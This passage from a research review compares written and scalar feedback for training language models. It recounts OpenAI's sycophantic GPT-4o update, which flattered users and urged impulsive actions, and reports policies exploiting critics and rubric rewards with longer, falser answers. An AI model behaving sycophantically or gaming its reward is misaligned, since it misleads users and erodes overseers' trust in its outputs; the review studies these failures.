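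Filtering had the largest effect. It raised the gains from training on the revisions from 2.5 to 23.4 points on real users' requests and from 3.3 to 17.7 points on standard benchmarks. The filter was a reward model, so the method relied on a scalar to select the useful feedback. An ordinary reward model that had no information about individual users reached 77.0% on AlpacaEval when used directly, although that run also generated fresh answers during training and used selected prompts.

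User replies contain a real training signal, but so far it has improved general benchmarks only modestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues, for example, got small gains from self-distillation on WildFeedback.

### Who wrote the feedback

Most research on rich feedback uses feedback that no person wrote:

| Method | Source of the feedback in the main experiments |
|---|---|
| Fine-Grained RLHF | Paid workers |
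| Step labels (Lightman and colleagues) | People, but a reward model in the controlled comparison |
| Imitation learning from language feedback | People |
| RM-NLHF | People for 36,000 of 164,000 pairs, a model's estimates for the rest |
| Text2Grad | GPT-4o |
| RL from Text Feedback | Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than the policy |
| Critique-GRPO | A language model, or a rule that reports right or wrong |
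| Feedback-conditional policy | GPT-5-nano |
| SDPO | Error messages, test results and the model's own correct attempts |
| SDPO on conversations | Chatbot users |

The largest gains in this list, such as those of RL from Text Feedback on logic puzzles, came from tasks with checkable answers and feedback from programs or strong models. An error message accurately reports what happened, and a model that critiques a maze solution can give the correct route, but a person who reads an essay has no answer key. These results show that policies can learn from accurate, specific text, but not that people can supply it reliably or affordably.

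There is much less evidence for human feedback in particular. Human critiques only slightly improved RM-NLHF's judge. In 2023, people's comments on programs clearly beat those written by InstructGPT. A year later, contractors working for McAleese and colleagues preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on naturally occurring bugs. Human critiques are becoming harder to justify where a program or a strong model can find the fault. Their main advantage is in matters that only people can settle, such as what a particular user wanted.

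### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to reverse the update on April 28.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the clicks probably made sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

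Automated tests and trials with a small number of users looked good before the launch, but some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the positive numbers and launched the model despite these remarks. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future launches on qualitative evidence even when the numbers look good.

A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer but not whether the answer was honest or flattering, so the episode illustrates the information that a scalar can leave out. It is weaker evidence that scalars cause sycophancy, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no test of the click signal alone. The primary signal was also a reward in reinforcement learning, and it had been preventing the sycophancy that the thumbs-up reward encouraged. Written feedback might not have helped either,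 since a user who enjoys flattery can also praise it in writing.

The testers' remarks were useful because they had studied how OpenAI wanted the model to behave and judged it by a different standard. But they didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Their comments weren't used in training, so the episode is better evidence for heeding verbal warnings before a launch than for any training method.

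### When the critique is wrong

Models often change their answers when criticized, even if the criticism is wrong. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested this by telling chemistry models that their answers were wrong, whether or not they were. Depending on the stage of training, the models abandoned 22% to 32% of their correct answers and fixed only about 6% of their wrong ones. The damage was greatest after preference optimization.

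These rates determine how accurate a critic must be. Suppose the critic is right with probability $q$ when it calls an answer wrong. At the first training stage, where the models fixed 6.3% of wrong answers and abandoned 31% of correct ones, the expected change in accuracy per criticized answer is

$$0.063\,q - 0.31\,(1 - q)$$

which is positive only if $q$ exceeds 0.83. This applies to a bare verdict of "wrong". A critique that explains the error should do better when it is right, but it may also be more persuasive when it is mistaken.

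Even accurate feedback can make a model more likely to repeat its mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that had made a faulty tool call. When shown the call and its error message, the models repeated the call word for word on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from seeing the call again, whatever the message said. SDPO similarly lost accuracy when the self-teacher's prompt included the failed attempt.

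CriticGPT also reported imaginary bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. They could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting would produce the best training data. With Text2Grad's judge, there is a similar tradeoff between missing faults and penalizing good text.

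When training converts critiques into a score, policies can exploit the critic as they can any other reward model. Policies trained on rubrics learned to write longer answers with more false claims. A fixed judge also becomes less accurate as the policy changes. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one model proposes improvements to a language model and another predicts how well they will work. Early in training, 18% of the proposals that received a positive update were worse than their group's average. With a fixed predictor, this share rose to 55% by step 128. Continuing to update the predictor kept the share between 30% and 36%. The feedback here was numerical, but a critic that writes text could become outdated in the same way.

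Training directly on written feedback, as SDPO does, doesn't reward the policy for pleasing its critic, but the policy still learns the critic's mistakes. Exploiting a scalar reward usually takes many updates, because the policy first has to produce by chance a response that scores too high. A false critique can immediately push the policy towards a particular false claim. However, a person can check that claim, while a score of 0.4 contains no claim to check. Tayal and colleagues expect verifying feedback to become a bigger obstacle than producing it, and call for ways to trace where feedback came from.

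### Critics as assistants

Model-written critiques can help people find errors. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), labelers found more flaws with a model's help, and they adopted about as many of its critiques as unassisted labelers wrote. McAleese and colleagues found that people working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people alone and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone. These teams were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, so people mainly contributed by removing its false claims.

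Human reviewers don't remove all of an AI system's errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in the judge's output and wrongly objected to 10% of its correct judgments. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI system's suggestions on questions where the system was unsure. They adopted 77% of the correct suggestions and 61% of the wrong ones.

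Whether AI help improves human ratings depends on the kind of help. Jain and colleagues let the AI system rate the sentences it was confident about and gave people the other 280 of 1,918. People were more accurate than the system on those 280 (71.3% against 60.5%), which raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Showing people the search results and evidence raised it to 91.3%, but showing them the system's explanations, verdicts and confidence led them to rely on it too much. The benefit of showing evidence disappeared as raters gained practice.

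### Which feedback to buy

Don-Yehiya and colleagues provide a rough measure of what extra detail is worth. They had models revise answers with planted errors after receiving feedback of increasing detail:

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash, errors fixed | Qwen3-8B, errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

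Being told only that there was an error gave each model about a third of the benefit of a full correction. Being told what the error was gave Gemini 70% of the benefit but Qwen only 53%, so weaker models gain more from also being told the fix. All of this feedback was correct, which favours the detailed kinds, because a real person is more likely to make a mistake when correcting an answer than when just saying whether it is wrong.

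The time needed to give feedback depends mostly on how long it takes to understand the response. In an hour, a person can check about 25 sentences at the pace of Jain and colleagues' raters, compare eight or nine pairs of long answers, or write roughly one critique of a program. Marking spans adds only 9% to the time for a long comparison, so annotating 100 comparisons takes as long as making about nine more plain ones. That is worthwhile if the marks are even modestly informative. Detailed feedback is harder to justify when finding the fault takes an expert 50 minutes and a comparison takes seconds, as comparisons did for Christiano and colleagues' robot videos.

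Cheap comparisons are a better use of the budget than detailed corrections when people can recognize quality faster than they can explain it, as with tone or humour, and their explanations would be guesswork. Comparisons also make sense when the policy already produces good answers fairly often, so that a score only has to pick them out, and when raters disagree, so that the budget must cover several per response. A detailed correction is worth more when the error is factual and the policy almost never gets the answer right unaided. For example, one expert can write "air pressure falls with altitude", a fact that a thousand comparisons between two wrong answers would not supply.
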